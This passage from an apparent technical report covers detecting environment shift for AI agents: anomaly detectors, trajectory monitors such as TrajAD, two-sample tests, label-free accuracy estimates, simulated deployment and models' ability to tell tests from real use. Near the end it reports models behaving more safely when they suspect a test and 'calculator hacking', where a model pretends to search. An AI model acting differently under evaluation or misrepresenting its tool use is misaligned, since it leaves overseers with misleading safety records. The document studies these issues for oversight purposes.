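The networks' predictions tend to be similar for situations that were common in their training data and to differ for rare ones. Predictions of −1.1, −1.0 and −0.9 have a disagreement of about 0.007. The formula doesn't include the real next state, so the disagreement is still about 0.007 if the engine fails and the real speed is −1.6. It rises only after the failure has carried the spacecraft into states that were rare in the training data.

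A small but lasting change may never produce a single striking error. The cumulative sum, a method from 1954 for monitoring industrial processes, adds up small excesses over time:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the residual, such as the prediction error at step $t$, $\nu$ is its normal average, called the reference, and $k$ is an allowance called the slack. Suppose the residual is 1 above the reference at every step, the slack is 0.5, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches 5. Each step adds 0.5, so the alarm comes after ten steps. A single residual of 3 above the reference adds 2.5, and the sum returns to zero within five steps if the residuals go back to normal. A permanent excess of 0.4 never adds to the sum because it is smaller than the slack.

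The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends a slack of half the shift the user wants to detect. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, this gives the shortest average delay for a shift of that size at a given rate of false alarms. To set the slack this way, developers have to guess the size of the change in advance.

Real residuals are noisy, so the delay varies. For a slack of 0.5, a threshold of 5 and a shift of one standard deviation, the software maker SigmaXL calculates an average delay of 10.38 steps. Starting the sum at half the threshold cuts the delay to 6.35 steps, with a false alarm about every 430 steps. An agent that runs 10,000 commands a day would trigger about 23 false alarms a day.

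Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, object to thresholds that developers tune by hand, because tuning requires some knowledge of the changes to come. Their agents have a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe next. The monitor compares the model's full estimate of the current state, based on both the agent's history and the latest image, with three poorer estimates, based on the history alone, the image alone, and neither. Suppose the estimate from neither is 10 units from the full one, and the estimate from the image alone is 2 units from it. The image has brought the estimate 8 units closer, so the monitor raises an alarm if the history-only estimate is more than 8 units off. In normal operation that estimate might be 1 unit off, but after a change in the environment it might be 12. The limit is calculated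 from the model and changes with every observation, but its reliability depends on how well the model was trained.

### Which changes the detectors catch

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors in LunarLander, a game in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The agent observes eight numbers, including the craft's position, speed and tilt. Mittag and colleagues trained one policy (the rule by which the agent chooses its actions), fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, and tested them on nine kinds of change, with 20 runs for each. A run lasted up to 500 steps, and the change began a third of the way through.

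They added five of the changes to the recorded observations after the run, so the agent never reacted to them. The other four altered the game while the agent was playing.

A detector can easily seem better than it is in such a test, because many scores drift upwards during a normal run. Mittag and colleagues tested a detector that measured how quickly a run diverges from similar normal runs. Its AUROC was 0.901 when they compared steps after the change with steps before it. But it also separated late steps from early ones in runs with no change, with an AUROC of 0.812. They therefore compared each step after the change with the same step of an unchanged run from the same starting conditions, and the AUROC fell to 0.539.

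The table gives averages over all nine changes, using this stricter comparison for AUROC and false positives. In this study a "positive" is an altered step, so the false-positive column is the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold catches 95% of altered steps. The delay is the number of steps from the change to the first alarm at each detector's own threshold. Runs without an alarm count as 334 steps.

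| Detector | AUROC | False positives | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM (prediction error) | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features (averages, trends and the like over recent steps) | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density (how common the state was in normal runs) | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder (error after compressing and rebuilding the input) | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
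| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Trajectory divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The results differ widely between kinds of change, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the results of the detector with the highest AUROC for each kind of change.

| Change | Best detector | AUROC | False positives | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
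| Noisy readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Engine control stuck on an old action | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All movements larger than normal | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
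| Movements that grow gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Readings several steps late | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Larger movements after one action only | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Faulty readings are easy to catch, except for late ones, which are correct readings from a few steps earlier and look normal on their own. Changed dynamics are much harder to catch. When only the main engine's effect changed, PEDM did little better than guessing and never raised an alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* had found the same difference in seven simulations, including LunarLander, with average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics.

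Detection also depends on the size of the change. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times as large as normal, but 0.608 when they were 15% larger than normal. A worn brake or a slightly slower database would be closer to the smaller change.

The stuck control shows how actions shape later observations. The log contained the action the agent had chosen, not the one the craft carried out. The density detector did best because the fault soon took the craft to places it had rarely been. An operator would learn that something was wrong, but not that the control was stuck.

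PEDM had the highest average AUROC but the slowest alarm. Its alarm threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and many altered steps scored above their normal counterparts but below that threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't reflect this problem.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tested fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten policies in each. They set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of normal steps stay below. PEDM's average delay was now 12.5 steps, but about 5% of normal steps raised false alarms, or around 50 in a normal run of 1,000 steps.

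The lower threshold is probably not the only reason for the shorter delay, because the main comparison covered only the four kinds of change that the researchers could scale consistently in every environment. Three were easy kinds of faulty reading, and the fourth was the stuck control. The comparison left out late readings, which were hard even for the study's new detector. Its AUROC on them in LunarLander was about 0.68.

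That detector combined a model that predicts the next state with one that reconstructs the previous state. It had the highest average AUROC, 0.958 against PEDM's 0.917. But a version with only the forward model did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler one. They attribute the improvement to including the action, averaging the score over recent steps and correcting it for its normal drift. Including the action raised the AUROC by only 0.010. Their policies nearly always chose the same action in a given state, so the state already gave most of the information about the action. An agent whose actions vary more in a given state might benefit more.

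The cumulative sum did poorly in both studies. In the follow-up, it took an average of 182.5 steps to raise an alarm, but it was adding up deviations in the raw state, which changes a great deal during a normal landing. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* applied it to prediction errors instead and reported average delays of about five to seven steps. However, the method raised false alarms on roughly 10% of normal steps, which the paper describes as far too many for practical use.

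### Disturbances that last

A smudge on a robotaxi's camera lens causes similar errors in one image after another. In 2024, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* argued that tests had neglected such time-correlated disturbances, because researchers usually added fresh random noise at each step. Its simplest test uses noise of the form

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

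where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise and $\phi$ is the share of the previous disturbance that carries over. With $\phi = 0$, each disturbance is independent of the last. With $\phi = 0.95$, a disturbance of 1 leaves 0.95 at the next step and about 0.6 after ten. The agents trained with independent noise, and partway through each test run the noise became correlated but kept the same overall strength.

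PEDM largely failed, with an average AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the dynamics. PEDM scores one step at a time, and each step on its own looked ordinary. The paper's own detector, DEXTER, calculates 794 statistics for each state variable over the last ten steps and did better in almost every case. PEDM was still better at detecting most large, sudden changes.

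Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced the 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the last ten values. The other is the similarity between the latest value $x_{10}$ and the nine before it:

$$k = 1.5 \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\right)$$

where $\sigma$ controls how quickly the similarity falls. If a sensor reads 2 ten times in a row, the average is 2 and the similarity is 1.5. If it alternates between 1 and 3, ending on 3, the average is still 2. The squared differences now add up to 20, so with $\sigma^2 = 10$ the similarity falls to 0.2. The average responds to a lasting change in level, and the similarity to a change in the pattern.

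For each state variable, DEEDEE then uses an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees, to measure how easily the pair of statistics can be separated from normal pairs. The overall score is the average across variables. The table gives average AUROCs calculated from the published results for 24 tests with correlated noise, in CartPole and in a simulated robot arm called Reacher.

| Detector | AUROC, correlated noise | Training time |
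|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.60 | 4 minutes |
| DEXTER | 0.75 | 20 minutes |
| DEEDEE | 0.82 | 2 seconds |

DEEDEE beat DEXTER in 16 of the 24 tests and tied in one. Most of its advantage came from the robot arm. But DEEDEE has a setting, $\sigma$, that Aljaafari and colleagues had to tune on 100 further episodes, which DEXTER did not need.

Simple statistics can be much worse than a transition model at detecting other kinds of change. When Aljaafari and colleagues made large changes to how the robot arm's actions took effect or added a constant force, PEDM's AUROCs were between 0.95 and 0.99, and DEEDEE's were between 0.65 and 0.72. A company that doesn't know what kind of change to expect therefore has reason to run both a transition model and a detector that works on a window of recent steps, although each adds its own false alarms.

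### Language-model agents

A transition model for a terminal agent would have to predict text, but the same command can return different text in normal use as file sizes, dates and process numbers change. A single changed word, however, may matter a great deal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable agent skills, warns that changes in tools and data formats can break a skill, and finds that current systems largely lack proactive detection of such changes. Benchmarks such as *GLOVE* (2026) and *AdaExploreBench* (2026) test whether the agents themselves notice them.

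Monitors for language-model agents usually examine what the agent does. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a model to read the record of a task, which consists of the instruction followed by the agent's thoughts, actions and observations. TrajAD decides whether the record contains an anomaly and, if so, at which step it began. It has three kinds of anomaly:

- **Task failure:** faulty reasoning or a wrong action prevents the agent from completing the task.
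- **Process inefficiency:** the agent completes the task but takes unnecessary steps, such as going round in a loop.
- **Unwarranted continuation:** the agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished.

Real examples with the exact faulty step marked are scarce, so Liu and colleagues made their own. They took successful runs, inserted a fault at a chosen step, and had a language model continue from there as if the fault were part of the run. For instance, they made a task impossible by removing a tool it required. This produced 63,484 records, half of them faulty. People who checked 500 of them agreed with the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with the marked step in 94.5%.

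TrajAD is Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fine-tuned on these records. Fine-tuning raised the model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed faults and false alarms, from 70.4 to 81.8 out of 100. It also raised the share of cases in which the model identified the exact faulty step and described the fault acceptably, from 5.5% to 53.8%.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the training carries over to a new domain. They trained a version on mathematics, reasoning, programming and web navigation, then tested it on "embodied" tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated space.

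| Model | F1 on embodied tasks | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 70.9 | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the four other domains | 83.1 | 38.3% |
| Fine-tuned on all five domains | 83.8 | 52.5% |

Detection carried over to the new domain almost completely, but finding the faulty step did not. The result is less general than it looks, because Liu and colleagues used the same method to produce faults in the new domain as in the training data. TrajAD may have learned partly to recognise how a language model continues after an inserted fault. In addition, half the test records were faulty. Faults are rarer in real use, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

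TrajAD detects faulty agent behavior, not unfamiliar environments. An agent can get stuck in a loop on the machine where it was trained, or work flawlessly on an unfamiliar server. If a missing tool makes a task impossible, TrajAD should flag an agent that continues anyway but not one that stops and reports the problem, even though the environment changed in the same way for both.

An agent's behavior can also look normal after a harmful change in its environment. The agent that reported zero errors in the UTF-16 logs followed a sensible procedure, and its record contains no loop or other obvious fault. Faulty behavior is in one respect a more useful measure than novelty for setting autonomy, because it is more closely related to actual loss. But a monitor can detect it only after the agent has started to go wrong.

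### Alarms that come too late

Much of the delay comes from the design of the detector. If a transition model predicts ten steps ahead, the detector cannot check the forecast until ten steps have passed, though a longer forecast can help with slow changes such as sensor drift. Averaging scores also adds delay. When Mittag and colleagues averaged the score over 20 steps in their follow-up study, instead of using only the latest one, the AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.969 and the delay rose from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

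Some of the delay comes from the environment. Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that an agent may not encounter a change immediately, and that the effects may appear only after several actions. They also warn against waiting for the agent's rewards to fall, because by then it may be too late to recover.

How much a delay matters depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. If a robotaxi's monitor takes ten readings a second, ten steps last one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. A cumulative sum that takes ten steps to detect a change can limit damage that builds up gradually, such as a script corrupting one record at a time, but it cannot prevent a terminal agent from deleting a database with a single command.

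TrajAD checks the record at fixed intervals. If it checks after every five steps, it can't detect a fault at step 6 until step 10, after four more actions. Liu and colleagues propose that the agent then return the environment to its state before the fault and try again. This works in a container that can be restored from a saved copy, but not for a payment or an email. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) notes that rolling back an agent's message history doesn't undo the agent's effects on the world. Some tasks therefore need a corrective action or a person to repair the environment before the agent can continue.

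A monitor can calculate ensemble disagreement before the agent acts, because the formula needs only the current state and the proposed action. It could therefore hold back a command when the networks predict different results. But if a familiar command now has a new effect, as with the synchronised folder, the networks will all predict the old result and the monitor will let the command through.

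## Comparing two environments from samples

Comparing the two environments before deployment avoids the delay of relying on a monitor. The comparison needs a sample from each environment, which can consist of requests, camera images or records of whole episodes.

### Telling the environments apart with a classifier

If two environments differ, a classifier may be able to learn which one an item came from. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) turns this idea into a test. Suppose a company has 400 episodes from an agent's test machines and 400 from its own servers. It labels the first group 0 and the second 1, shuffles them and splits them in half. It trains a classifier on one half to predict the label and checks accuracy on the other half. If the episodes come from the same distribution, accuracy stays near 50%, which is chance.

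The classifier's error rate on the held-out half, $e$, gives the proxy distance, also called the proxy A-distance. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) gives the formula as

$$d = 2(1 - 2e)$$

If the classifier gets half of the 400 held-out episodes wrong, $e$ is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it gets 40 wrong, $e$ is 0.1 and the distance is 1.6. The distance reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier gets none wrong.

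If the two environments are identical, the accuracy varies around 50% with a variance of $1/(4n)$, where $n$ is the number of held-out items, according to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022). For 400 items, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% is two standard deviations above chance. With 10,000 items, 51% is equally strong evidence of a difference, but the proxy distance is only 0.04. No two real environments are exactly alike, so a large enough sample will nearly always reveal some difference. The company should therefore consider the size of the distance as well as the test result.

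The same paper notes that the test works poorly on small samples, because the half used for training cannot count towards the result. The distance also depends on the classifier. A weak classifier may miss a real difference. A strong one may separate the episodes perfectly by the machine names in the command prompts, which would give the maximum distance even if the names made no difference to the agent's work. The company can remove names and dates before it trains the classifier, but it has to guess which other details are irrelevant.

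### Comparing average similarity

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't require a classifier. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, start from a class of smooth functions that give each item a number. They look for the function whose average differs most between the two environments, and that largest difference is the MMD. For a suitable class of functions, the square of the MMD can be calculated from similarities alone:

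$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent items from the first environment, $y$ and $y'$ are independent items from the second, and $k$ is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between two commands from the test machines, 0.5 between two from the servers, and 0.3 between a test-machine command and a server command. The squared MMD is 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.5. If the average similarity between environments were 0.55, the average of the other two, the squared MMD would be 0.

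With some kernels, including the widely used Gaussian kernel, the MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. With other kernels, it can be 0 even when the distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues mention one that can't distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one of them has many more extreme values. A robotaxi company that used such a kernel to compare braking distances in two cities might not notice that one city has more emergency stops.

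The calculation also shows where the environments differ. For any item, the company can subtract the item's average similarity to the server sample from its average similarity to the test sample. The most negative results belong to situations that are common on the servers and rare in the tests, and these are good candidates for new tests. The main drawback is the number of comparisons. With two samples of 10,000 items each, computing every ordered pair of the 20,000 items takes about 400 million similarity calculations, although faster approximations exist.

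An MMD has no natural scale, because it depends on the kernel and the features. A company can interpret the number by comparing it with the MMD between two environments where it already knows the agent works. If the MMD between the old city and the new one is no larger than between summer and winter in the old city, the inputs have changed by an amount the robotaxi has handled before, though they may have changed in a different way.

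### How distance limits error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new environment. Leaving out a term for the size of the samples, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The error of classifier $h$ in the new environment $T$ is at most its error in the old environment $S$, plus half a divergence, plus $\lambda$. The divergence is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in a class $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees in $S$ and how often it disagrees in $T$. $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of errors in $S$ and $T$ that a single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. Ben-David and colleagues call that classifier the ideal joint hypothesis, $h^*$.

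The bound follows from three facts. In the new environment, $h$ can be wrong only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there exceeds their rate in the old environment by at most half the divergence. In the old environment, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong.

If a classifier has an error of 5% in testing, the divergence is 0.4 and $\lambda$ is 0.02, its error in the new environment is at most 5% + 20% + 2% = 27%. With a divergence of 1.6, the bound is above 80%, which is almost useless to the company. Adding the term for sample size loosens the bound further. For linear classifiers with 99 features, 10,000 items from each environment and 95% confidence, that term alone is about 1.8, which is more than the maximum possible error rate of 1. The bound therefore shows what a prediction depends on, but it rarely gives a usable prediction for a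 modern network.

Estimating the divergence takes no correct answers from the new environment, but estimating $\lambda$ does. For example, suppose an agent either deletes or archives old logs on request, and two companies send it the same requests equally often. Deleting is always correct at the first company, and archiving is always correct at the second. No classifier can tell the two companies' requests apart, so $e$ is 0.5 and the proxy distance is 0. The MMD is also 0. But if the agent always deletes, its error is 0 at the first company and 1 at the second.

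Any action an agent takes on a given request is right at one company and wrong at the other. Its error rates at the two companies add up to 1, so $\lambda$ is 1. The bound becomes 0 + 0 + 1, which is useless because an error rate can never exceed 1. A better measure of the inputs would not help, because input samples from the two companies are indistinguishable from two samples from the same company.

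Adding information to the input can help. If each request included the company's record-keeping rules, one agent could be right at both companies. $\lambda$ would then be close to 0, even though the distance between the inputs would have grown. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies the language-model version of this problem, in which a relevant variable changes but the model cannot capture it from the text. The paper argues that established methods address only changes that the model can observe. It also derives a bound for inferring the strength of the omitted variables, but using the bound requires correct answers from the new environment.

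### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

A company cares more about the agent's success rate than about the distance between the two environments. Several methods estimate that rate from unlabelled data, meaning inputs without their correct answers.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which gives more weight to test cases that are more common in the new environment. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of file tasks and 60% of database tasks. If 80% of the tests are file tasks and the rest are database tasks, its overall score is 88%. If only 30% of tasks in the new environment are file tasks, the weighted estimate is 70.5%. This estimate is accurate only if the agent would succeed at each kind of task equally often in both environments. The paper notes that most estimation methods make the related assumption that $P(Y \mid X)$,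 the probability of an outcome given the input, stays the same.

Average thresholded confidence, from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), uses a model's confidence in each answer to predict its accuracy on new, unlabelled cases. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 labelled reference cases wrong. The method finds the confidence level that 10 of the 100 cases fall below, say 0.7. If 25 of 100 new cases fall below 0.7, the predicted accuracy is 75%. The prediction would be too high for a model that becomes more confident on unfamiliar inputs, as the BBC news summariser did.

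Two further methods are based on a regularity among image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted data. On most of their datasets, a model's accuracy on the familiar data strongly predicted its accuracy on the shifted data, across different architectures and lengths of training. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other on a transformed scale, the points lay close to a straight line. They also reported a weaker relationship on some datasets, including Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

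Finding that line requires labels from the new environment. Agreement on the line replaces accuracy with the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which needs no labels. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) explains that when accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of models usually follows one with nearly the same slope and intercept. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of reference inputs and 80% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 60%. The line through these points turns a reference accuracy of 85% into a prediction of 70%. (The actual method first transforms the percentages in the same way as for accuracy.)

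The models must make different mistakes for this to work. Lightly fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so they agree too often in the new environment. The 2024 paper tested the older language models GPT-2 and OPT, and varied the copies in three ways. For questions about Amazon reviews, the predictions were off by an average of 6% of the true score when each copy started with a different random last layer. The error was 10% when only the order of the training data differed, and 16% when each copy was trained on a different subset of the data. Several runs of one commercial agent would probably be a poor ensemble too, because they would also repeat each other's mistakes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can even rise under a shift while the answers are consistently wrong.

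### When the estimates fail

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison, tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models and measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was right, 0 means it was no better than random, and −1 means it was exactly reversed. The last column of the table counts the methods with a correlation above 0.7.

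| Dataset | What changed | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar faults | 0.951 | 0.991 | 9 of 10 |
| Amazon | Reviews by different people | 0.749 | 0.810 | 3 of 9 |
| iWildCam | New locations of wildlife cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA | Mostly blond men instead of blond women | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0 of 10 |
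| CheXpert | X-rays from a different group of patients | 0.052 | −0.530 | 1 of 10 |

The methods did best on artificial faults, which earlier studies had used most. The hair-colour dataset, CelebA, shows one reason for the failures. Most of the blond people in the training photographs were women, so the models learned to associate blond hair with women and confidently labelled blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence counts those mistakes as correct answers.

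These methods do not necessarily fail when the inputs change a lot. Nine of the ten worked on NICO++, in which the objects appear against very different backgrounds. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the relation between image and label changed comparatively little. These tests also measure how well a method ranks models, whereas a company with one agent needs to know that agent's actual success rate. A method can rank models perfectly while overestimating every model's success rate by 20 percentage points.

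Models that do better in testing can even do worse in deployment. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks trained on Camelyon17, 100 times each, with different random starts and lengths of training. For nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on familiar hospitals were less accurate on the new one. Some features can be useful in one environment and misleading in the other. If cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the training photographs, relying on the background improves accuracy on similar photographs but reduces it on photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass.

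Earlier studies had not reported such reversals. Teney and colleagues showed that the reversals also disappeared from their own data when they kept only the models with the longest training and plotted all ten networks on one graph, which hid the pattern within each network. They found some degree of inverse correlation in four of five other datasets. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced the same effect with wrong labels in the training data and many irrelevant features, and found that more training data could make it worse. A company that always deploys the agent with the highest test score may therefore choose one that performs worse in deployment than an alternative.

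Research on language models is newer and has mostly tested question answering. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates a model's confidence without using correct answers. When the languages in the calibration data differed from those in the test, the method's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. But a variant that also used token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed. According to the paper, the method's statistical guarantee no longer holds under such shifts.

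### What to sample before deployment

All of these calculations need samples that a company may not have, because the model's training data is usually secret and the agent has not yet acted on the company's servers.

The company can use the agent's test episodes as the reference set instead of the training data. The distance then measures how far the servers are from the tests, so an environment may seem new even though the model saw many like it in training. However, the company knows how often the agent succeeded in the tests, so this distance is more relevant to whether that success rate will carry over to the servers.

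Old support tickets and command logs can represent the new environment. They show what employees ask for and what the servers return to human engineers, but not the situations that the agent's own actions would create.

The company can get closer to those situations by letting the agent propose actions without carrying them out. The agent reads the same output as an engineer and suggests a command, and the engineer decides what to run. The engineers can also mark each proposal as acceptable or not, which provides the correct answers that the other methods lack. If they accept 180 of 200 proposals, the estimated error is 10%, with a margin of about 4 percentage points if the proposals are independent. This would identify the agent that deletes logs at a company that archives them. But once the engineer runs a different command, the agent no longer sees the consequences of its own choice.

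Developers can do something similar with records from an earlier model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehavior appeared in these replies to forecast how common it would be after release. The analysis covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations.

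The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases in which the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

Williams and colleagues also separated the effect of new inputs from the effect of an imperfect simulation. They regenerated replies to GPT-5.4's own conversations, so the inputs were right and any remaining error came from the simulated environment. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for any kind of misbehavior would have been about 2.5-fold. Comparing user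 messages would have missed the larger source of error, which was the difference between how the simulated and real environments worked.

Simulation is harder for agents because they read and change files, databases and other systems. Running an untested agent on live systems could cause the damage the company wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model as a simulator, which generated the responses to the agent's commands, and tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, records of past commands and read-only access to network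 services.

A company could use the same method for its own servers, but the simulator can reproduce only what its records contain. If nobody recorded that a synchronisation service copies deletions to forty laptops, the simulated deletion will affect only one folder. Realistic-looking output therefore doesn't prove that the simulated dynamics are right.

Outside researchers usually lack private records. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. They say agents would need a separate check because WildChat contains only chats.

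### Models that recognise tests

A language model can serve as the classifier that distinguishes tests from deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first systematic measurements to Needham and colleagues in 2025, who asked nine models whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. Such work mainly aims to find out whether models might behave differently in tests, but the results also show how different the tests are from deployment.

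Williams and colleagues report the percentages needed to calculate a proxy distance. If tests and real conversations are weighted equally, the distance is twice the difference between the share of tests that the model labels as tests and the share of real conversations that it labels as tests. GPT-5.2 labeled as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the episodes in six groups of conventional tests, 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. The distance from real use is therefore about 1.87 to 1.89 for the conventional tests and almost 0 for the simulation.

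GPT-5.2 judged the transcripts without training on examples of each kind, so a trained classifier might find differences that it missed. A distance near 0 therefore does not prove that the simulation matches deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. The classifiers distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, with AUROCs above 0.7. GPT-5.2 also recognised conventional tests largely by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Changing the file name would reduce the distance without making the task any more like real work.

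Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts and found AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. They also found a flaw in how researchers had collected deployment data. In one experiment, models from all three companies judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the judgments, although every transcript came from real use. A company that compares a new agent's tests with its previous agent's logs would therefore partly measure the difference between the agents. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend using deployment transcripts from the same model family as the model under test. Their own transcripts come from public sources and are unlikely to match any provider's real traffic.

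Either the tasks or the environment can give a test away. The UK AI Security Institute separated the two in a study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They summarised real tasks that the institute's staff had given to the coding agent Claude Code, then repeated those tasks in a simulated version of its software. Claude models had to decide which of two transcripts was the test. Most did worse than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models still recognised the institute's tests for sabotage of safety research, which ran in the same simulation, so the unusual tasks gave those tests away rather than the environment.

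All the real transcripts in that comparison came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judge had produced its own test transcripts, so some of the 62% may reflect a difference between models. A company could still use the design. To see the effect of the environment, it could compare runs of its own tasks in the test container with proposal-only runs of the same tasks on its servers. To see the effect of the tasks, it could compare its own tasks with benchmark tasks in the same container.

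A difference unrelated to the task can still matter if the agent reacts to it. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control simulated robots on hazardous tasks. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, 24% of the episodes were unsafe, compared with 39% of the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and in one episode the model suspected a test but poured the dangerous liquid anyway. If suspicion makes a model more careful, its record in recognisable tests will look safer than its behavior in deployment, even when the tasks are identical.

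## Measuring the complexity of an environment

Comparing samples shows how much two environments differ, but not whether the new one is larger, more varied or harder to work in. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes complexity, which describes the space of possibilities in an environment, from difficulty, which is the challenge a specific novelty poses within that space. The paper counts as novel anything that was missing from the agent's training environments, whereas Boult and colleagues, in their formal theory, also consider whether the difference matters to the task.

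An environment's complexity, its difficulty for the agent and its novelty to the agent can each change without the others. If a company stores ten times as many customer records in the same format, its database has far more possible states, but the agent's usual queries work as before. If the company gives the agent less computing time per request, a familiar task becomes harder although the environment is the same. If it replaces every tool with an equivalent one under another name, the tools are new to the agent, but the number of possible actions hasn't changed, and an agent that reads the help pages may do just as well.

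Complexity can even rise while difficulty falls. Doctor and colleagues give the example of a boulder in a maze, which adds an object to the environment but makes the maze easier if it blocks a wrong turning. In another of their examples, a self-driving car has to move forward one metre, which is much easier than beating a strong chess player, even though the real world is far more complex than a chessboard.

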